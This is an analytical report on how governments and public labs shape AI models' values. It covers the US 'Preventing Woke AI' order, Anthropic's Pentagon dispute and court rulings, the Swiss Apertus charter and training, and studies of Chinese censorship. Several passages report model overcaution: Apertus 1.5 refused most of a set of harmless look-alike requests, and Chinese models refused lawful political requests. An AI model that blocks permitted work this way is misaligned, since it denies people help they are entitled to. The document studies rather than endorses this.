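On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. One of its complaints was based on a real incident in 2024, when Google's image generator drew America's founders and other historical figures as people of different races. Google apologised and suspended the feature.

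The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them. A company that publishes its specification and system prompt could argue that users can readily see its judgments. On that reading, the order is largely a transparency rule and could help outsiders detect value capture.

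Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), to tell agencies how to apply the order. Every new contract for a language model must include the two principles. Agencies must ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guides for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask about system prompts, content filters, tests for political bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. The memorandum advises against demanding a model's weights. It exempts national security systems, although it encourages them to follow the same rules, and it lapses after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

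An agency can cancel the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation, but the memorandum gives no test for identifying a violation. Suppose an employee at the Labor Department asks whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs, and the model replies that economists disagree. An official who thinks the answer is obviously yes, or obviously no, could report the reply as biased. The agency would then decide whether the model had been neutral.

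Under the memorandum, agencies should also consider applying the principles to models they develop themselves, and should document how they trained and evaluated those models. A government lab could therefore face the same standard as a company. A company can decline the contract, but the lab would answer to the administration that wrote the standard and would judge the result.

In theory, the order governs only what the government buys. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make health charities adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving its money. A funder can decide what its money pays for, but it has much less right to control what the recipient says elsewhere. By the same logic, an agency can specify the model it wants but would have a weak legal case for telling the supplier how to train the model for everyone else. In practice, the agency's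 requirements could still affect other customers, because a company may find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies the government than to maintain two.

### The purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many contracts for the rest of the government, went further in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let agencies use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies, and overridden any conflicting terms of service.

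The draft also stated the neutrality principle more strictly than Vought had. It left out the exception for judgments that users can see and, like the president's order, gave DEI as its example of an ideological dogma, so a rule meant to be neutral named only one side's ideas. The government could test the system at any time with its own questions, and didn't have to show the supplier the questions or the method. If an agency cancelled the contract because the system broke the principles, the supplier would pay the reasonable costs of removing it. The supplier would also have to make commercial efforts to carry out later White House directives on AI, so its obligations could change after it signed.

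According to the draft, the rule on refusals did not require a supplier to retrain its model or alter its weights. That limit would have been hard to apply because many refusals come from post-training, and removing a filter or rewriting a system prompt would not have stopped them. A model might have kept refusing after its supplier had met all the clause's requirements.

GSA revised the draft after receiving comments. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that commented on both versions with three other organisations, reported in August that the revision dropped the demand for outputs for "all lawful purposes" and added privacy safeguards. The revised draft kept the unbiased AI principles, the government's private benchmarks and the decommissioning costs. EPIC and its partners called the principles technically infeasible and vulnerable to political misuse, and warned that developers might change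 their models to suit whichever administration was in power.

A buyer is entitled to test what it pays for, and an agency would have good reason to reject a chatbot that lectured its staff. But if GSA published its questions, suppliers and the press could check whether the government was penalising bias or disagreement. The companies at least had a chance to object before the terms took effect, and the most contested demand was dropped.

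### Whether suppliers changed their models

No supplier seems to have announced that it retrained a model to satisfy the order, though some evidence hints that suppliers responded to it. In October 2025, three months after the order, OpenAI published a test of political bias and reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. In November Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from the left and the right and compares the quality of its answers. Vought's memorandum, issued in December, mentions paired political prompts as an example of the evidence that agencies might request.

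The timing is consistent with the order having influenced both companies, but also with other explanations. Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and both companies have customers across the political spectrum. The order may have sped up existing work, or only encouraged the companies to publicise it. Comparing models from before and after July 2025 wouldn't show whether the order had an effect, because developers change many other things between versions.

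A clearer example of a supplier accommodating the government was unrelated to the order. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Anthropic also supplies national security users with dedicated models called Claude Gov.

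This arrangement shows that a government customer can sometimes get a model to refuse less just by reporting a problem. Few people would call it value capture, because disease specialists have legitimate questions that a company might not want its model to answer for everyone, and nobody hid the arrangement from the people using it.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began with a contract worth up to $200 million that the department awarded in July 2025. By then, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the government had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month investigation. Anthropic's terms for military customers permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal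 autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

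When the two sides met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He then gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. No court has decided whether the president could use it to force a developer to retrain a model.

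The two threats are hard to reconcile, because using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would have meant treating the company as a danger to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that all federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and the formal designation letter was dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

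### Uses and values

The dispute was more about permitted uses than trained values. A usage policy is a promise by the customer, and Anthropic had no way to see how the Pentagon used Claude or to enforce the two restrictions technically. Dropping them would have changed what soldiers were allowed to ask for, but not how the model judged or framed a question.

The distinction became less clear in court. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model after installation, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to follow the company's own moral and policy judgments. At a hearing in July, they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not inspect one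 as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

A skilled developer at any supplier could hide a slant that ordinary testing would miss. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model of its kind, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Citizens using a government's own model would have the same reason to worry about what officials had put into it.

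### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. The California case went to Judge Rita Lin, who had also ordered agencies to restore the University of California's grants. She suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had written in its memorandum that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone treating them as a security problem. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to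 respond, and that a law meant for saboteurs did not cover a supplier that argued about its terms.

The government had a plausible argument that elected officials and the commanders who answer to them decide how a democracy fights, and that a contractor with a veto over particular uses would share that power without having been elected. Lin accepted much of this. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk reported, but it did not let the government punish Anthropic across the economy for saying why it had refused.

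On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled differently on the second designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld by two votes to one the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was a reasonable response to the company's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

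If Katsas meant that Anthropic might switch Claude off remotely, the undisputed evidence in California contradicts him. If he instead meant that Claude might refuse an order because of how Anthropic trained it, the court allowed the Pentagon to exclude a company partly because of its model's possible values. Commanders have an interest in knowing what a system will refuse to do in combat, but this reasoning would give officials grounds to prefer suppliers whose models refuse less.

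Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had already appealed against the March injunction, and ABC News expected it to fight the August ruling too.

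### Who can claim free speech

Anthropic could bring these cases because the First Amendment covers companies as well as professors and universities. But when the government is a customer, courts normally weigh a contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations efficiently. Lin decided that this more lenient test did not apply, because a ban on doing business with unrelated private companies goes far beyond cancelling a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test.

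A government-run lab would have no comparable claim. It is part of the state, and the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment doesn't limit the government's choice of its own messages. In 2009, the Court allowed a city in Utah to display a Ten Commandments monument in a public park while refusing one from another religion. Courts would probably treat the answers of a government's own chatbot similarly, although none has ruled on the question. A minister who ordered the lab to make its chatbot praise the minister's housing policy might break some other law, but the lab couldn't sue for retaliation if it was punished for refusing.

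The lab's staff would have little more protection, because *Garcetti v. Ceballos* would apply to them. In that case, a Los Angeles prosecutor wrote a memo warning that a police affidavit contained serious misstatements. He alleged that his superiors then reassigned him and denied him a promotion. The Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 because writing the memo was part of his job. An engineer at a government lab who wrote a memo objecting to a slanted line in the system prompt would be in the same position.

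Whistleblower laws protect federal employees who report illegality or gross mismanagement and, since 2012, some who report censored research. They might not protect an employee who reports a lawful instruction to describe a policy more favorably.

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so employees of private companies have no claim under it against their employer either. An engineer fired by Anthropic for objecting to Claude's training, for example, could not use it. But a company can resist the government on behalf of everyone who works there, whereas in a government lab the employer is also the source of the pressure. A university lab can also go to court, as the researchers in California did.

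In her August ruling, Lin protected Anthropic's public defence of its restrictions. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, points out that she did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. A company that refused in private and never told the press might have a weaker case, and it would have less evidence if officials cancelled its contract without insulting anyone.

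### What resistance cost

A court first protected Anthropic 27 days after Trump's announcement, and Lin issued a final judgment after six months, but neither ruling gave the company complete relief. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief insisted after Lin's first order that the ban still stood.

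Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a non-military contract for the Food and Drug Administration.

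Still, Anthropic could afford to lose this business and pay its lawyers. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because her injunction had by then blocked the measures in her case. A start-up that depended on one large Pentagon contract could have gone bankrupt before any judge ruled on its case. The protection that companies have is therefore most useful to the few that depend little on government money.

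Winning also can't oblige the government to buy anything. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the safeguards reported in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Because the Pentagon had a substitute, Anthropic had less bargaining power, but the Pentagon also had no need to commandeer Claude. The government has other powers that don't depend on a contract, including export controls, which it used temporarily in June 2026 and which can cut a company off from customers abroad.

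The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. After the company announced its Mythos model in April, White House officials discussed working with it on cybersecurity, and according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model. A supplier whose technology the government badly wants has some protection apart from the courts, though it would last only until a competitor caught up.

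Other suppliers probably took this as a warning. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or a hearing. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising their disputes with the department. If so, the next company to receive such a demand may accept it in a private negotiation, without its users or a court knowing what it gave up.

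## How have existing public labs chosen their models' values?

The American and British institutes test other developers' models, but a few publicly funded labs build their own. The best documented is the team behind Apertus, a family of language models. It comes from two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The team released the first version in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights for the two models.

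The Swiss state supports the project mainly by letting the team use a public supercomputer. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) estimate that the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices. The grants' stated aims include protecting Switzerland's "digital sovereignty" and making products for industry and public administration, but they don't specify how the model should discuss immigration or the army. The scientists decided that themselves. Sanders and Schneier, who interviewed one of the project's leaders, report that the scientists did not want to take political input or give up authority over the project.

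### The charter and the survey

The team began by writing the Swiss AI Charter, a specification with 11 articles. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) traces the charter to Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. Much of it would suit any chatbot, including the clauses on putting accuracy before style, admitting uncertainty, refusing to help with violence and not pretending to be human.

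The article on collective decisions is more recognisably Swiss, and more political. Under it, the model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes, favour local and decentralised solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Many people would accept that as general advice, but a model that followed it closely would have leaned against abolishing the army, which about 36% of Swiss voters supported in 1989.

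To find out whether the public agreed with the charter, the team recruited 163 Swiss residents through an online panel and a university research lab. About 88% of them passed a basic attention check. They read each article and chose one of five answers about how far AI chatbots should follow it, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. (The 11 rates they publish average 96.4%, a negligible difference.) With neutral answers included, about 91% of responses favoured the article.

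The survey's main weaknesses are that its respondents were not a random sample and that its question was easy. Few people oppose accuracy or courtesy. People start to disagree when two principles conflict, or when someone has to apply one to a particular dispute, and the survey didn't ask respondents to judge answers to contested questions. Respondents also had to rate each article as a whole, so somebody who liked seven of the clauses on collective decisions but disliked the one about radical change had no way to express that. The small sample size matters less because, with agreement this high, a random sample of 143 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points.

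Respondents also ranked the articles by importance, putting verified facts and sound reasoning far ahead of everything else and collective decision-making near the bottom. The survey is therefore decent evidence that Swiss residents want what most people want from a chatbot. It offers less support for the part of the charter that developers in another country probably would not have written.

### From the charter to the model

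The charter played almost no part in the first stage of post-training, in which only 226 of about 4.2 million example answers concerned it. It mattered in the next stage, which resembled the reward training described earlier but used an AI model instead of human raters. The team assembled about 381,000 uncontroversial questions, such as math problems, and 73,000 controversial ones. A ready-made reward model scored answers to the uncontroversial questions. For the controversial ones, the team gave the full text of the charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it rate each answer from 1 to 9.

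Some candidate answers came from models made by Meta and Alibaba, often playing a randomly chosen character so that the answers would differ. Apertus itself wrote ten more for each question, and these served as the reference answers. An answer's rank is the share of the ten reference answers that scored no higher than it did. The training method, called quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), converts this rank into a target:

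ln(new probability / old probability) = rank / β − C

The old probability is the chance that the model would have written this exact answer before the stage began, and the new probability is the chance training aims for. β is the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and C is the same for all answers of a given length. The team divided the penalty by the length of the answer, which gave an average β of about 0.03.

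If an answer's rank rises from 0.5 to 0.8, C cancels out and the target on the left rises by 0.3 / 0.03 = 10. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the answer's target probability becomes about 22,000 times what it was at the lower rank. Spread over the roughly 170 fragments of text in a typical answer, that makes each fragment about 6% more likely. The team also used very small training steps, so the model probably moved only part of the way towards its targets.

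At a β of 0.03, C is about 29.8, so only answers ranked at roughly 0.9 or higher should become more likely than before. An answer that beats or equals all ten references should become about 33 times as likely. An answer ranked at 0.8 should become only about 1/24 as likely, even though it beat most of the alternatives.

Whoever controls the ranking therefore has great power over the model. The formula doesn't account for how much better one answer is than another. If several answers to a question score between 6.7 and 6.9, a slight change in how the judge model interprets one clause of the charter could move an answer from the middle of the group to the top. That would affect training as much as a large change would. One new sentence in the charter would affect how answers to all 73,000 controversial questions are scored. Replacing the judge model could have a similar effect without any change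 to the published charter.

Few people would need to know about such a change. Schlag, one of Apertus's leaders, says in the presentation *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that the model learned its behaviour "without direct human feedback". A company that secretly changed its guidelines for human raters would risk a rater objecting or telling a journalist, much as NASA's press chief at Goddard objected to monitoring a climate scientist. A judge model applies whatever text it receives. The main limit is that the judge can only rank answers that some model has written, so editing the charter can't promote a view that none of those answers takes.

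### A company's model as interpreter

Alibaba's models scored the answers, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also decided which questions were controversial and therefore subject to the charter. The team found that its decisions matched labels from volunteers at the two universities 73% of the time. The volunteers were unanimous on only 52% of the questions, so part of the model's disagreement with them reflects how hard the task is.

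The team also tested Qwen3-32B as a judge. They had the model make a good answer worse step by step, adding errors, bad logic or missing parts, and then checked whether its scores fell in the right order. This is a reasonable test of whether a judge recognises a bad answer, but it doesn't establish whether the model judges "neutrality" as Swiss residents do, because a well-written answer can be partisan. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so people in other countries have reason to check how a Chinese model like Qwen interprets a clause about democratic debate, though the rules aren't evidence that its scores for Apertus were slanted. A panel of Swiss raters could settle this by scoring a few hundred of the same answers.

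The Apertus team has published the charter, the judge's instructions, the training data and the code, so a researcher in another country could have a different model judge the same answers and count how many change rank. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this for ChatGPT or Claude.

Publishing a model's values doesn't settle whether the right people chose them. Sanders and Schneier, who support public AI, point out that Apertus lacks the public oversight that citizens expect of an electricity or water utility. The Apertus team has privileged influence over the model, but that influence is neither hidden nor at odds with the project's stated purpose, so it isn't value capture. But it does leave the model's values to unelected experts, which defenders of political control would object to. The team said it planned to open the charter to wider participation.

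### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 and renamed its specification the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The technical report that followed in October, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), describes a new way of training on the charter. Apertus answers a question, then a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the answer alongside the charter and writes a sentence or two of advice. The team calculates how likely each word of the original answer would have been if Apertus had seen this advice, then trains Apertus towards those probabilities without showing it the advice.

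This separate stage of training on the charter used just 8,354 questions, all from a collection about safety, and took two hours. Only the 8-billion-weight model went through it. The team left it out of the larger model because that model seemed to get worse at mathematics, but they later traced the problem to a mismatch in software settings.

The team also released the smaller model from before the charter training, so outsiders can measure what that training did. On the team's own measure of how closely answers follow the charter, it raised the score from 56.8% to 66.7%. This is better evidence that a written specification can change a model than OpenAI or Anthropic has offered for its own document. But the previous stage, in which Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B rated answers only for helpfulness, had already raised the score from 34.3% to 56.8%. The larger model reached 72.2% without any separate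 charter training. Following the charter, as the team measures it, seems to mean largely being helpful by Qwen's standards.

For the charter stage, the team also tried having Apertus criticise its own answers instead of using Alibaba's model as the judge. The resulting model followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4%, but scored roughly 3% lower on mathematics, so the team kept the Alibaba model. A university team with no investors therefore chose test performance over fidelity to the charter, although self-criticism would not have removed Alibaba's influence entirely, because Qwen had already shaped the model doing the criticising.

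Some of the new model's tendencies were probably not chosen by anyone. Xu and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% by the end, while the larger model went from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some requests in the test deserve a refusal, so not every refusal is an error. Still, the increase conflicts with the charter, which warns against paternalism, and with the instructions to the judge in the charter stage, which cautioned against teaching the model to refuse too much. Most of the increase came before the charter stage, in the stage that rewarded helpfulness. Like OpenAI's flattering update, it shows that a reward can change a model's values in ways its developers didn't intend.

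Apertus 1.5 also sometimes claims that another company made it, particularly in less common languages, which the first version did not do. The team searched its post-training data and found nothing that attributed the model to another developer. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model learned this from text written by other companies' models, and cite research in which one model acquired another's traits from data that showed no visible sign of them. If a false identity can pass between models this way, a political slant might too, and a public lab could miss it even after checking its data carefully.

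The charter also reaches users through the system prompt. LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, lists a system prompt for Apertus 1.5 that restates much of the charter, including an instruction to support gradual progress over abrupt change. Anyone who runs the model can delete that instruction or add others. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and no one can tell from the published files what instructions an office like that has added.

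### Who decides at other labs

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes the OLMo models and publishes its data and code, as the Swiss team does. Its researchers choose the examples and preferences that shape OLMo. They have also influenced Apertus, because the Swiss team drew most of its questions for both versions from Ai2's published collections. Ai2 is not under public control and relies on Google and Nvidia for computing, according to Sanders and Schneier. Both companies make models that compete with OLMo. Ai2 is also partly funded by a 2025 grant from the National Science Foundation, which has dropped research for political reasons.

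AI Singapore, a government programme, develops SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. It trained the earliest versions from scratch on openly licensed text. Later versions, including the fourth generation, are mostly adaptations of models from Google and Alibaba. Sanders and Schneier attribute this to the difficulty of balancing cost with usefulness. AI Singapore can still choose the examples it adds, but Google and Alibaba selected the pretraining text and have not disclosed it. A minister in Singapore who wanted to influence the model, or a scientist who wanted to correct a slant in the original, could therefore change only the later stages of training. AI Singapore plans to base a future version on Apertus, whose training data it could at least inspect.

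OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of about 20 universities, computing centres and companies, led from Charles University in Prague and funded largely by the European Union. Tan and colleagues describe it as the largest current EU-funded project to build open multilingual models. They explain that earlier European projects divided public computing among so many national models that none had enough for a frontier system. Pooling the work should also make it harder for any one government to dictate the model's values, since its officials would have to persuade partners in other countries. But it may also leave nobody clearly responsible for those values.

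In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's government funds both the university behind the K2 models (MBZUAI) and the research institute behind Falcon. Hereditary rulers govern the country and insulting the state is a crime, so a lab director who refused an order could expect little support from the courts or the press. Yet Schlag classes K2 as fully open, along with Apertus and OLMo, because its developers share the data, methods and weights. A lab can therefore be transparent about its training without being independent of its government.

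Outsiders seldom take part in these decisions at any open lab. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects, including some run by companies, research institutes and volunteer groups. They found that a selected few do the early work and that participation broadens mainly after release, when the developers have already set the model's values.

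Sanders and Schneier mention no attempt by politicians or funders to change Apertus's charter. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since their account relies partly on the project's own leader and interference often becomes public only years later. The other labs' funding and ownership show who could apply pressure but not whether anyone has, and technical reports would not record informal pressure such as a phone call from a ministry.

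Lia Rumantscha, an outside group that promotes Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, helped pay for work on Apertus 1.5. Xu and colleagues thank it for supporting one of the researchers. The model translates into several varieties of Romansh much better than its predecessor did. This kind of influence is harmless because it is public and serves people whose language most developers ignore.

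### The distance from the frontier

None of these labs makes a frontier model. Xu and colleagues compared Apertus 1.5 with other open models, all without extended reasoning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions on which guessing would score 25%. EuroLLM, another European project that trained on public computers, is separate from OpenEuroLLM.

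| Model | Developer | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public universities | 76.5% | 64.0% | 32.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B | European consortium | 69.0% | 43.2% | 32.1% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Ai2 | 80.1% | 79.6% | 35.3% |
| K2-V2 70B | MBZUAI | 88.1% | 85.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Alibaba | 89.5% | 89.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 90.5% | 96.4% | 72.1% |

The two company models have less than half as many weights as Apertus and still beat it easily. Alibaba and Google give these models away, and Google sells much stronger ones. Sanders and Schneier judged the first Apertus comparable to the model behind the original 2022 ChatGPT, which put Apertus about three years behind at its release. K2 shows that public money can produce a model much closer to the companies' free ones, but it too is well short of the frontier.

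Schlag said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the Swiss project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". About 20 researchers worked mainly on the first version over six months, and some 80 others contributed part of their time. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* that people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times within a year, but found it still too weak at important tasks to compete easily. ChatGPT has more than a hundred times as many weekly users as Apertus had downloads in that year, although the two measures aren't equivalent.

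An official or company that wanted to influence public opinion would gain little by changing Apertus, so the project's independence has not had a serious test. A public lab whose model was as capable and popular as ChatGPT would attract far more attention, and its scientists might find it harder to keep politicians out of their decisions.

Some Swiss politicians already have a reason to care what Apertus produces. Bajour, a Basel news outlet, has used it to build a tool that searches years of cantonal parliamentary transcripts for contradictions between what politicians said and what they later did. Bajour runs its own copy of the model, which nobody in government can alter, but a politician who disliked the results could still press the universities that develop Apertus to change the next version.

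## Do models from public labs and companies differ in the values they express?

Asking public labs' and companies' models the same political questions would be the most direct way to find out whether their values differ. Ideally, the models would come from two labs in one country that used the same training text and computing power and differed only in ownership. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Researchers have mostly grouped models by country, language or company, and only a few of their samples include a model from a public lab or a state-controlled firm. China provides the most useful evidence, because its state labs and private companies work under the same government and its content rules are unusually explicit.

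### Comparisons across countries

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Without mentioning politics, they first asked a model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They converted these ratings to numbers between 0 and 1, then averaged them across people who shared one of 61 tags, such as support for the European Union.

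The values models expressed varied with country and language. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from private companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's seemed to be aimed at an international audience and Baidu's at a domestic one.

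The sample included one clearly public project, Teuken, from a German consortium funded by the federal economics ministry. Its answers in French and Spanish were outliers towards the progressive end. Teuken's developers wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, so this could mean that a public lab got the values it wanted. But the result could also be due to Teuken's size, which is 7 billion weights, against an estimated 123 billion for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Each model rated its own descriptions, so a small model that misjudged their tone could appear to have unusual opinions. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes of the differences they measured.

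### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Developers must also screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the registration in 2024 and that the regulator ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025.

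The rules don't distinguish between state and private developers, but they exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. A state lab that only publishes research therefore avoids the main obligations, though its managers would still answer to the government in other ways.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, nearly all of them in both Chinese and English. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. For most models, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI reviewers more than 90% of the time.

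When asked sensitive questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were also false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so differences in capability probably don't explain it. Each model's refusal rate also changed less between Chinese and English than it differed from the rates of the other country's models, so Chinese-language training text probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

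ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, is the closest to a university model. Researchers at Tsinghua University developed it with Zhipu, a company that grew out of their work. Pan and Xu suggest that its academic origins might explain why it refused less. But they tested a version released before the Interim Measures took effect, and that timing could explain the result equally well.

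The pattern of refusals points more specifically to the government's concerns. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, some supporting the government and others opposing it. They set the same activities in Beijing and Shanghai, in Washington and Atlanta, and in invented towns, changing only the cities and the word for the government. Chinese models, all from private companies, were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the organising supported the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media also targeted organising more than opinion.

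Private ownership evidently didn't keep the government's concerns out of these models. It is less certain how much more Chinese models refuse overall. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political ones. This difference could easily be chance, because the test included only four models from each country, and about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

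### State labs and companies under the same law

Two private Chinese companies can comply very differently with the same censorship rules. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 had censored. QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13, or about 0.1%. Selecting prompts that R1 censored exaggerates the gap between the models, but that rate is still strikingly low for a model from a company subject to the same rules.

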